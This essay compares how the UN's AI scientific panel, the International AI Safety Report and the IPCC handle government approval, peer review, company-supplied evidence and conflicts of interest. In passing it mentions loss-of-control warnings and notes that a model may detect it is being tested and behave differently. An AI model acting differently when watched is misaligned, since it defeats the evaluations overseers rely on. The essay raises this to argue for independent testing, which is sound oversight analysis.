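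UN staff work more closely on the text than governments do. The report lists nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments, and three people from the UN's university who helped with editing and drafting. Those three answer to the panel on content, to protect its independence. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, helped pay for the work.

The UN AI panel still has to settle many of its rules. At the IPCC, governments decide the rules of procedure in the Plenary. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write the panel's rules without guidance from governments. The panel doesn't seem to have published any rules on reviewing drafts or settling disagreements. Nothing in the resolution would stop it from asking governments for comments.

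The Safety Report already works this way. In rules published in February 2024, the UK government gave the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Advisers nominated by governments meet at least twice while the report is being written, and the chair tries to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, and advisers who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's adviser did this in the interim report, according to Pouget and colleagues, recording a concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative".

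The British government wrote those rules for the first report and planned to review them before any later ones. The page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still refers to them, although the 2026 edition describes the advisers' role more narrowly. Even so, an adviser nominated by Kenya or India sees a full draft of the Safety Report. Oddly, neither government has a right to see a draft from the UN panel, even though that is the panel governments created together.

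### How the UN AI panel became independent

The first draft of the resolution, dated 19 March 2025, proposed two bodies. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes an advisory committee of 40 people, elected by the General Assembly but serving in a personal capacity, and a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. By August, negotiators had replaced both with a single panel of 40 experts.

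In between, governments argued about how independent the experts should be. Oweke recalls that developing countries asked for a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and for more say in nominations. They were asking for much less power than governments have in the IPCC, because guiding the panel's administration would not have let them edit the report. Rich countries still "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

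Each side probably had practical reasons. A country with few AI researchers can expect little influence over a panel of scientists, so its diplomats are its best chance of getting its concerns into the report. Rich countries already have the researchers. Some may also have feared that authoritarian governments would use a formal link to pressure the panel, a concern the United States later raised about international bodies in general.

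Developing countries won some smaller points. The Secretary-General had to consider governments' nominees, and the number of meetings with the Assembly rose from the one a year allowed in a June draft (United Nations, 2025). Governments agreed much more easily that technology companies should have no influence over the panel. They couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, and Oweke writes that they adopted a "vague resolution" out of political expediency. The panel therefore has some of its freedom because governments couldn't agree, and those that wanted a link can ask for one again when the Assembly reviews the arrangement in 2027.

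### Three plans for involving governments

Hughes and colleagues argue that those who have to act on an assessment need to help make it. When governments take part at every stage, as they do at the IPCC, officials learn the science and the authors learn what officials need to know. The IPCC's ties to the climate negotiations also make it easier to hold governments to findings they have approved. Hughes and colleagues accept that these ties bring politics into the assessment.

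They were writing about antimicrobial resistance, and their argument applies less well to AI. According to the UN AI panel, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". If everyone who must act should help write the report, then so should the companies, which governments were determined to keep out. The argument still gives governments a role, because they could regulate the companies, but government approval of the report would not commit the companies themselves.

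Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports, one written with governments and one by independent scientists, because they thought no single process could be fast, remain scientifically independent and win political support worldwide. They named three possible homes for the independent report: the network of national AI safety institutes, whose future was uncertain; the OECD, which has a limited membership; and the International Science Council, which has weaker funding. The UK government (2025) later agreed to keep running the Safety Report's secretariat until it and other countries found a permanent home.

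The UN has not followed its half of this plan. Its panel also works independently and reports every year, so there are now two independent reports and none that governments have helped to write. Pouget and colleagues also described a lighter model, used by the UN-backed biodiversity panel, in which governments help to set the scope of a report and approve its summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. The UN AI panel could let governments help to set the scope of its reports without letting them approve the summaries. It has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks" from governments, which could, for example, ask it to study AI in tax collection without having any control over its findings.

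Morse and colleagues tried to fit approval into a yearly timetable. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 governments for three-year terms, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to all. The council would include the countries with the most advanced AI, because the panel would lose credibility without them. The council would also approve the choice of experts. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change it. Any single government could add a footnote of dissent. The council would aim for consensus on the whole report but could approve it with a two-thirds vote.

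The footnotes are modeled on treaty reservations, which let a country join a treaty while rejecting part of it. The council resembles the 35-country board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also makes important decisions by a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues rejected the IPCC's consensus rule partly because a yearly report leaves too little time to reach consensus.

This is probably the most workable plan for approval, but it drops one of the IPCC's safeguards, the authors' right to refuse wording that the evidence doesn't support. A two-thirds vote would "overrule" the experts, so the council could insert a false finding or delete a sound one. The council would need an extra rule, such as requiring the experts to confirm that an amendment fits the evidence.

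### What approval could cost

Pouget and colleagues warn that political involvement can dilute findings, especially where the science is very uncertain, as with the likelihood of future scenarios. Several of the UN AI panel's warnings involve this kind of uncertainty, such as those about humans losing control of AI systems. A delegate who wanted to weaken such a warning could often do so by making a fair point about the evidence. The IPCC's authors can answer objections with decades of measurements, but the AI panel's members would have less evidence to cite.

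Statements about responsibility, like the figures on country income groups that governments deleted in Berlin, would probably be at even greater risk. According to the UN AI panel's executive summary, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Poorer countries could cite those numbers when asking for money or access to chips. In an approval session, the United States or China could have argued that the estimate was unreliable, or demanded so many qualifications that other governments gave up on including it.

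Independent scientists can also be cautious about naming countries. In its account of AI in elections, the panel mentions robocalls that imitated "a sitting Head of State" without saying which one. It also describes a presidential election that judges annulled after digital interference, but names the country, Romania, only in a footnote. Whatever its reasons, the panel wrote this way even though no government had a veto. Removing government approval therefore wouldn't end diplomatic writing, though it would let a panel be blunt when its members want to be.

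Approval would also take time. The panel published its report about 17 weeks after its first meeting. IPCC governments normally get eight weeks or more to review a draft. A review of that length would have taken almost half of the panel's time, even without an approval session.

### One sentence under different rules

In its section on human rights and democracy, the UN AI panel cites a study of 37 countries, which found that language models "rate countries with tighter media control more favourably". The panel suggests that state media might influence AI systems through training data. If a government fills its newspapers with praise for itself, a model trained on those newspapers may repeat the praise.

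Suppose several governments that control their press want the sentence removed. They would have a scientific argument, because the panel cites only one study for the comparison. A correlation between media control and favourable ratings could also have other causes. But these governments would also have an obvious political interest in removing the sentence.

| Rule | Who could change the sentence | What one dissenting government could do |
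|---|---|---|
| IPCC consensus | All governments together, if the authors agree that the new wording fits the evidence | Hold up the sentence, or have its disagreement recorded |
| Two-thirds council | 27 of the 40 governments | Add a footnote |
| UN AI panel today | The panel's 40 members | Complain to the co-chairs or in public |
| Safety Report, 2024 rules | The chair | Ask for a footnote or appendix through its adviser |

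Under IPCC rules, the sentence would be fairly safe in the body of the report, where it is now, because governments go through only the summary line by line. It would be at risk if the authors wanted it in the summary. One government objecting alone might give way under pressure, but several together could probably keep it out, however many others supported it. A likely compromise would be "training data can influence AI outputs", which is true but leaves out the state media.

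With a two-thirds rule, the objectors would need 27 votes to change or delete the sentence, so 14 governments could protect it by voting against the change. The objectors would probably settle for a footnote disputing the study. But 14 governments could also refuse to approve the whole annual report, and by threatening this they might win changes they didn't have the votes for. The finding could still appear in the expert working groups' more detailed reports, which the council would not vote on.

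Under the current rules, the panel published the sentence and no government could stop it. Two of the panel's members are Chinese and one is Russian, but they serve as individuals. One disadvantage for readers is that the UN AI panel is the only one of the four arrangements with no stated way to record a government's disagreement in the report.

Approval looks more useful for another passage, in which the panel calls a "United Nations-based platform" a "promising option" for hosting regular talks between AI companies, governments and scientists. The United States, which has said it will not cede authority over AI to international bodies, would probably have blocked this passage under the consensus rule. With a council, it would have needed 26 other votes to remove the passage, and would probably have had to settle for a footnote.

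In this case the objection would have been reasonable. The panel belongs to the UN and is supposed to avoid prescribing policy, so it should be careful about recommending the UN for a job. The panel does list other venues and describes the platform as an addition to them. A government reading a draft could have pointed out the problem in a written comment, and the panel could have fixed it without anyone needing a veto.

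### Does approval buy commitment?

Supporters of government approval can accept slower, more cautious reports if governments then feel bound by them. The United States does not fit this argument well. It had the right to approve IPCC summaries for more than 30 years and still withdrew. It also objected to the UN AI panel, whose text it had no right to approve.

We can learn little about the effect of government approval from either decision, because the same administration made both and distrusted international bodies in general. A right to edit the UN report is very unlikely to have changed its position. The administration voted against the panel's members almost five months before there was a report to approve. It also nominated no adviser for the 2026 Safety Report, on which governments can comment without committing themselves to anything.

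The earlier American record is a little more encouraging. Until 2025 the United States had attended every IPCC plenary, under presidents with very different climate policies. Officials who had spent years working on the texts may have wanted to protect that work. But attending required little of the country and gave it influence over the summaries, so it could have kept attending without feeling committed to the findings. Saudi Arabia has also stayed in the IPCC, and its delegates were still resisting text about fossil fuels in 2023. Approval seems at most to commit a government not to dispute the text openly, and a new government may not feel bound even by that.

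Such a limited commitment can still be useful in negotiations. At the 2022 climate conference in Egypt, governments took the figure of a 43% cut in emissions from a summary they had approved, and nobody had to argue again about where it came from. AI has no comparable treaty talks in which delegates could use an approved text, so approval would currently help the UN AI panel less than it helped the IPCC.

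The *International AI Safety Report* asks less of governments' advisers, who "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries, according to the UK government's list of them. Advisers who have read the drafts and had their comments answered may do this willingly, but one who is a university professor can't commit a government to anything.

Governments will have a chance to commit themselves in 2027. The General Assembly has asked the co-chairs of that year's Global Dialogue to help governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, and the UN AI panel's next annual report is due in time for that meeting. Governments could use the consultations to say which findings they accept and how they intend to act on them. They would still argue over wording, but only in their own statement, so the panel's report would stay as the scientists wrote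 it.

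## Can the IPCC's method work when the evidence is new and held by companies?

An AI panel could use most of the IPCC's rules on sources, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, but not its timetable. IPCC authors have several years to assess many thousands of papers, mostly by researchers at universities and public institutes. AI panels have to report every year on products that private companies build, test and largely keep to themselves. The Safety Report has so far done more than the UN AI panel to get outsiders to check its drafts and to show readers which evidence comes from companies.

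### The time that review takes

The IPCC's rules set aside at least 22 weeks for three rounds of review, with six weeks for the outside experts and eight for each of the two rounds that involve governments. Governments can agree to shorten these rounds, but the authors also need time to respond to the comments. The UN AI panel had about 17 weeks for its whole first report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met this deadline by putting off most outside review. It describes the July report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which is to feed into later reports. The rushed reference list has 386 entries and includes at least ten works twice, among them the Safety Report. Two entries on African languages in healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong. These errors are small and don't affect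 the main findings, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them, and perhaps more serious ones.

The Safety Report has taken longer. An interim version came out on 17 May 2024, according to the UK government (2024), and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates in between. Government-nominated advisers and civil society groups commented on the 2026 edition, and Bengio and colleagues also thank 18 companies and 71 informal reviewers by name. Unlike the IPCC, they don't appear to have published the comments or their replies, so readers can't tell what any reviewer asked for or whether the writers agreed.

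The UN AI panel can publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel announced its first brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The brief appeared on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version" and dealt with an incident from that summer, which no IPCC procedure could have covered so soon. Another brief, on how countries can build AI capacity, had come out by 20 November, the date on UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. An official who reads a brief may assume that it went through the same checks as an annual report, because both come from the same 40 experts. The panel could prevent this by stating on the first page who reviewed the text.

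Publishing quickly is less risky if a panel also corrects its mistakes quickly. Since 2011 the IPCC has had a protocol for correcting errors, and anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat. If the chapter's authors disagree, a small group that includes two Bureau members examines the claim, which can take four months. An independent committee may follow. The protocol covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, and new research has to wait for the next assessment. An AI panel would need a faster version and a separate way to add new findings. The UN AI panel says it will update its report "progressively throughout the year". These updates could both correct errors and add new findings, if the panel tells readers what has changed.

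### How old the evidence is

The IPCC sets a date after which authors may not add new papers, so its newest evidence is several months old at publication. The newest evidence in the AI reports is not much newer.

| Report | Published | Newest evidence | Gap | Next edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR6, Working Group I | August 2021 | Papers accepted by 31 January 2021 | Six months | No agreed date |
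| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | Published before December 2025 | About two months | About a year later |
| UN AI panel's preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | News story of 1 June 2026 | One month | May 2027 |

The long wait for the next edition would do more damage. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The UN AI panel cites a study that found the length of such tasks doubling every four to seven months. After one year, the half-hour figure would be too low by a factor of 3.3 if the length doubled every seven months, and by a factor of eight if it doubled every four.

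Even at the slower rate, the half-hour figure would be too low by a factor of 4,096 after a seven-year IPCC cycle, because the half hour would have become about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but even a small part of that growth would make a seven-year-old description of AI useless. A yearly report also goes out of date, but a government can still use it if it gives the trend as well as the latest figure.

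The evidence on some subjects changes more slowly. An annual chapter on jobs or schools, for example, will often assess much the same evidence as the one before. A panel could give such chapters a longer review and keep its quick procedure for chapters on what AI systems can do.

The dates in the table also make the UN report look more current than it is. The panel cites the Safety Report for several claims, and that report's evidence was seven months old by July. The panel's newest source is an Associated Press story about a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and the IPCC would not normally accept a news story as scientific evidence.

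### Preprints and company pages

The IPCC tells its authors to give priority to peer-reviewed literature, which other experts have checked before publication. They may also use reports from governments, industry and research institutions, but must check the quality of each source themselves. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social media and personal communications are never acceptable. One of the errors that led governments to tighten these rules was a wrong claim about Himalayan glaciers, which came from a report by the environmental group WWF that no journal had reviewed.

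An AI panel that applied the same rules strictly would lose a lot of its evidence. The first 50 entries in the UN AI panel's reference list support its opening chapters, and only 14 of them are papers from journals or research conferences. Thirteen are preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, and seven are pages published by AI companies. The other 16 include reports by international organisations and research groups, as well as a Reuters story.

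A preprint may later pass peer review, but in AI the delay can do harm. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, first published its findings on the length of tasks that models can complete on its website on 19 March 2025. The peer-reviewed version is in the 2026 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A panel that waited for that version would have told governments about the trend only after task lengths had at least doubled. Tech Policy Press lists this estimate among evidence from developers or people close to them, which seems unfair because METR is a separate organisation and its paper passed review.

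Peer review doesn't guarantee independence from the industry either. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) notes that the NeurIPS conference relies heavily on AI companies for funding and that many people from industry attend it. Bommasani, who also helped write the Safety Report, thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage these ties.

Some company pages deserve more trust than others. Four of the seven in the UN panel's list set out companies' own safety policies, and a company is the best source for what its policy says. It is a less reliable source for how well its product works or how dangerous it is, because it has an interest in the answer. A security blogger makes this complaint in flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, which says the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities bases its claims about Mythos,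 an Anthropic model, on three sources. Two are pages that Anthropic published on 7 April 2026, and the third is a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's programme for using the model to secure software.

The blogger calls this a closed circle, which is somewhat harsh because Mozilla is a separate organisation and can report what it saw. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so the panel may have had few other sources. Leaving the model out would have kept governments from hearing about a serious development. The panel would have done better to write "Anthropic reports that" before the claims and to say whether anyone outside the programme had confirmed them.

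### Tests that companies run on themselves

The UN AI panel acknowledges that the companies under evaluation largely design the methods for testing safety, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. It concludes that without independent testing like that of medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tech Policy Press objects that the panel still relies on developers' evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do, without explaining how it corrects for this problem.

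Independent researchers can't supply the missing evidence without companies' help. One way to check whether a model is honest is to train a second program to read the model's internal activity, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them access. They can test the model's behaviour through its public interface, but the results may be misleading because the answers may have been in its training data, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

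Any competent group of climate scientists can measure the temperature of the ocean, and if two groups disagree, a third can repeat the work. But when a company tests an unreleased AI model, others may be unable to repeat the test, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results come out.

According to Bommasani, the Safety Report doesn't require peer review and leaves its writers to choose good sources by three stated criteria: originality, impact, and openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. These are sensible, but a company's paper on its own model could do well on all three, because they don't include whether the source has a stake in the result or whether anyone has repeated the work.

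The report's citations partly make up for this. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk next to some references, apparently to identify company sources that have not passed peer review. In a table of examples, 11 of the 12 language models have one. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind helped to develop, has none, presumably because *Nature* published the paper on it. The report also names the source in the text when it matters, for example by attributing evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks to "security analyses by AI companies". The UN AI panel has no such mark, and adding one would take almost no effort.

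One IPCC rule could help an AI panel use unpublished company data. IPCC authors who cite something that isn't publicly available must send a copy to the technical support unit, and reviewers can ask to see it. The secretariat then stores it in case someone later alleges an error. An AI panel that adopted this rule could cite a company's internal test only if outside reviewers could read the results. Some companies would refuse to share them, but the panel could report that. Others might agree if the reviewers promised confidentiality, which the IPCC already expects of people who read its drafts.

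### What a confidence scale could add

IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. If they can estimate a probability, they may also use a fixed term, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%.

Neither the UN AI panel nor the Safety Report rates individual findings on a scale like the IPCC's, although Tech Policy Press has urged the panel to adopt one. The panel often uses words such as "may" and "could", which have no fixed meaning in its report, but it lists areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. The Safety Report identifies gaps in the evidence in each section.

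A passage about jobs shows how a confidence scale could help. The panel cites an American study, which found that employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the panel gives an age range only for the American figure, so the two studies may have measured different groups of workers, and they may also have used different methods. If the panel had to rate its confidence in the explanation, it would probably choose "low", and a minister might then hesitate to copy Danish labour law on the basis of that explanation.

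The scale would work less well for company evidence, because it uses agreement between studies as a sign of reliability. Agreement between five papers from one company is weaker evidence than agreement between five studies from five universities, because the papers are less independent of one another. If only one company has tested a model, there are no other results to compare with its own. An AI panel would therefore need to state who produced the evidence as well as how confident the panel is, for example "medium confidence, based only on the developer's tests".

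### Conflict-of-interest rules

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy dates from 2011 and resulted from the InterAcademy Council's review. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* justifies such rules by noting that allegations of bias can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be".

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy applies to its leaders, authors, review editors and support staff. A conflict is a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. A strong opinion is not a conflict if its holder doesn't stand to gain from it, and the IPCC deals with opinions by choosing a balanced team. Bengio's views on catastrophic risk would therefore not count as a conflict under these rules. Candidates fill in a disclosure form before appointment and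 must report later changes. In exceptional cases the IPCC can keep an author with a conflict if their contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable, but it should then make the conflict public.

The forms are confidential. Tech Policy Press contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable public database of its experts' interests, and the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. For the UN AI panel, Tech Policy Press recommends the fullest disclosure, a standing committee, and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

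The UN planned early on to require candidates for the panel to declare their financial, professional and personal interests. This requirement was in the draft on which ICC (2025), a business group, commented, and the final rules kept it, although the declarations are still not public. Members also promise not to take instructions from governments or any "other source", which would include an employer. But a company rarely needs to instruct its staff, since they already know which findings would embarrass it. Crippa and Bayer made a similar argument about career incentives in the IPCC. Their evidence was weak, but an employer who pays someone's salary has more direct influence over them than a government that might one day offer them a post.

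The panel names its donors, including the Omidyar Network Fund, but Tech Policy Press points out that it doesn't disclose the amounts or conditions of their funding. Tech Policy Press has itself received money from the Omidyar Network. According to Ahmed, the UN has since acknowledged "conflicts" over the panel's links with AI companies' funders. If the UN had published the declarations in February, when the General Assembly appointed the members, it could have explained any such links before a journalist found them.

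### Should company employees write the reports?

The IPCC does not exclude people who work in industry. Of the 237 experts on AR6's mitigation report in Crippa and Bayer's data, 14, or about 6%, worked in the private sector, some of them for oil and car companies. On the UN AI panel, four members, or 10%, work mainly for large American technology companies, by Oweke's count in the Council on Foreign Relations article. The real difference is larger, because the IPCC's 6% covers every kind of private employer, while Oweke's count leaves out companies outside the United States, such as Sberbank, where Andrei Neznamov works.

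The IPCC also has more protection than the UN AI panel against any one author's influence. An oil company's engineer writes as part of a chapter team, review editors check how the team answers comments, and the IPCC publishes the drafts. The engineer's employer doesn't control the evidence on climate change. The UN AI panel is much smaller, and some of its members work for companies whose products it assesses.

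The panel's section on open models, for example, mentions GigaChat, a Sberbank model, and cites a post by the company's developers. There is no sign that Neznamov worked on the passage, which also lists models from several other countries and companies. But if the panel required members to withdraw from text about their employers, and published a record of it, readers could check whether he took part.

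One reason to include company employees is that they know things no outsider does. A researcher who has trained a leading model can tell when a published claim is implausible or when a proposed safeguard would fail in practice. Another is that many of the best AI researchers work in industry, and a ban would exclude them.

Employees usually can't share what they know, which weakens this argument. Someone bound by a confidentiality agreement might realise that a paragraph is wrong but not be free to explain why. That person can still offer general expertise, but former employees and academics often have that too. Four employees also know the inner workings of at most four companies.

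The European Union (2025) decided that the experts on its scientific panel on AI should be "independent from any provider" of AI systems. That panel helps enforce the law against companies, so it needs a stricter rule than a body that only publishes assessments. A ban on employees would not make the UN AI panel fully independent. Oweke points out that industry funds much of AI research, so a professor with a large company grant could have as strong an interest as an employee. Declarations of interest need to cover grants, shares and consulting work as well as salaries.

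It would be better to keep company employees out of the writing and consult them in other ways. The Safety Report already comes close to this. None of its writers lists a leading AI developer as an employer, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft. They could point out mistakes, but the writers decided what to change. If the Safety Report also published the companies' comments, outsiders could see whether a company had corrected a fact or tried to soften a warning.

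A panel could also call companies as witnesses. It would send each developer the same written questions, such as which safety tests it ran before releasing a model and who outside the company had repeated them, and publish the answers. A witness speaks for the company and can get its permission to release information, which an employee serving in a personal capacity can't easily do. Companies could still refuse to answer, since neither AI body can compel them, but governments could see which questions each developer had left unanswered and follow up.

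The UN could apply this division to the next panel, but the current members will serve until February 2029. Until then, the four could advise on technical matters and leave the sections on their employers' products to others. The panel could also follow the IPCC's rule for exceptional cases and explain publicly why it needs each of them despite the conflict of interest.
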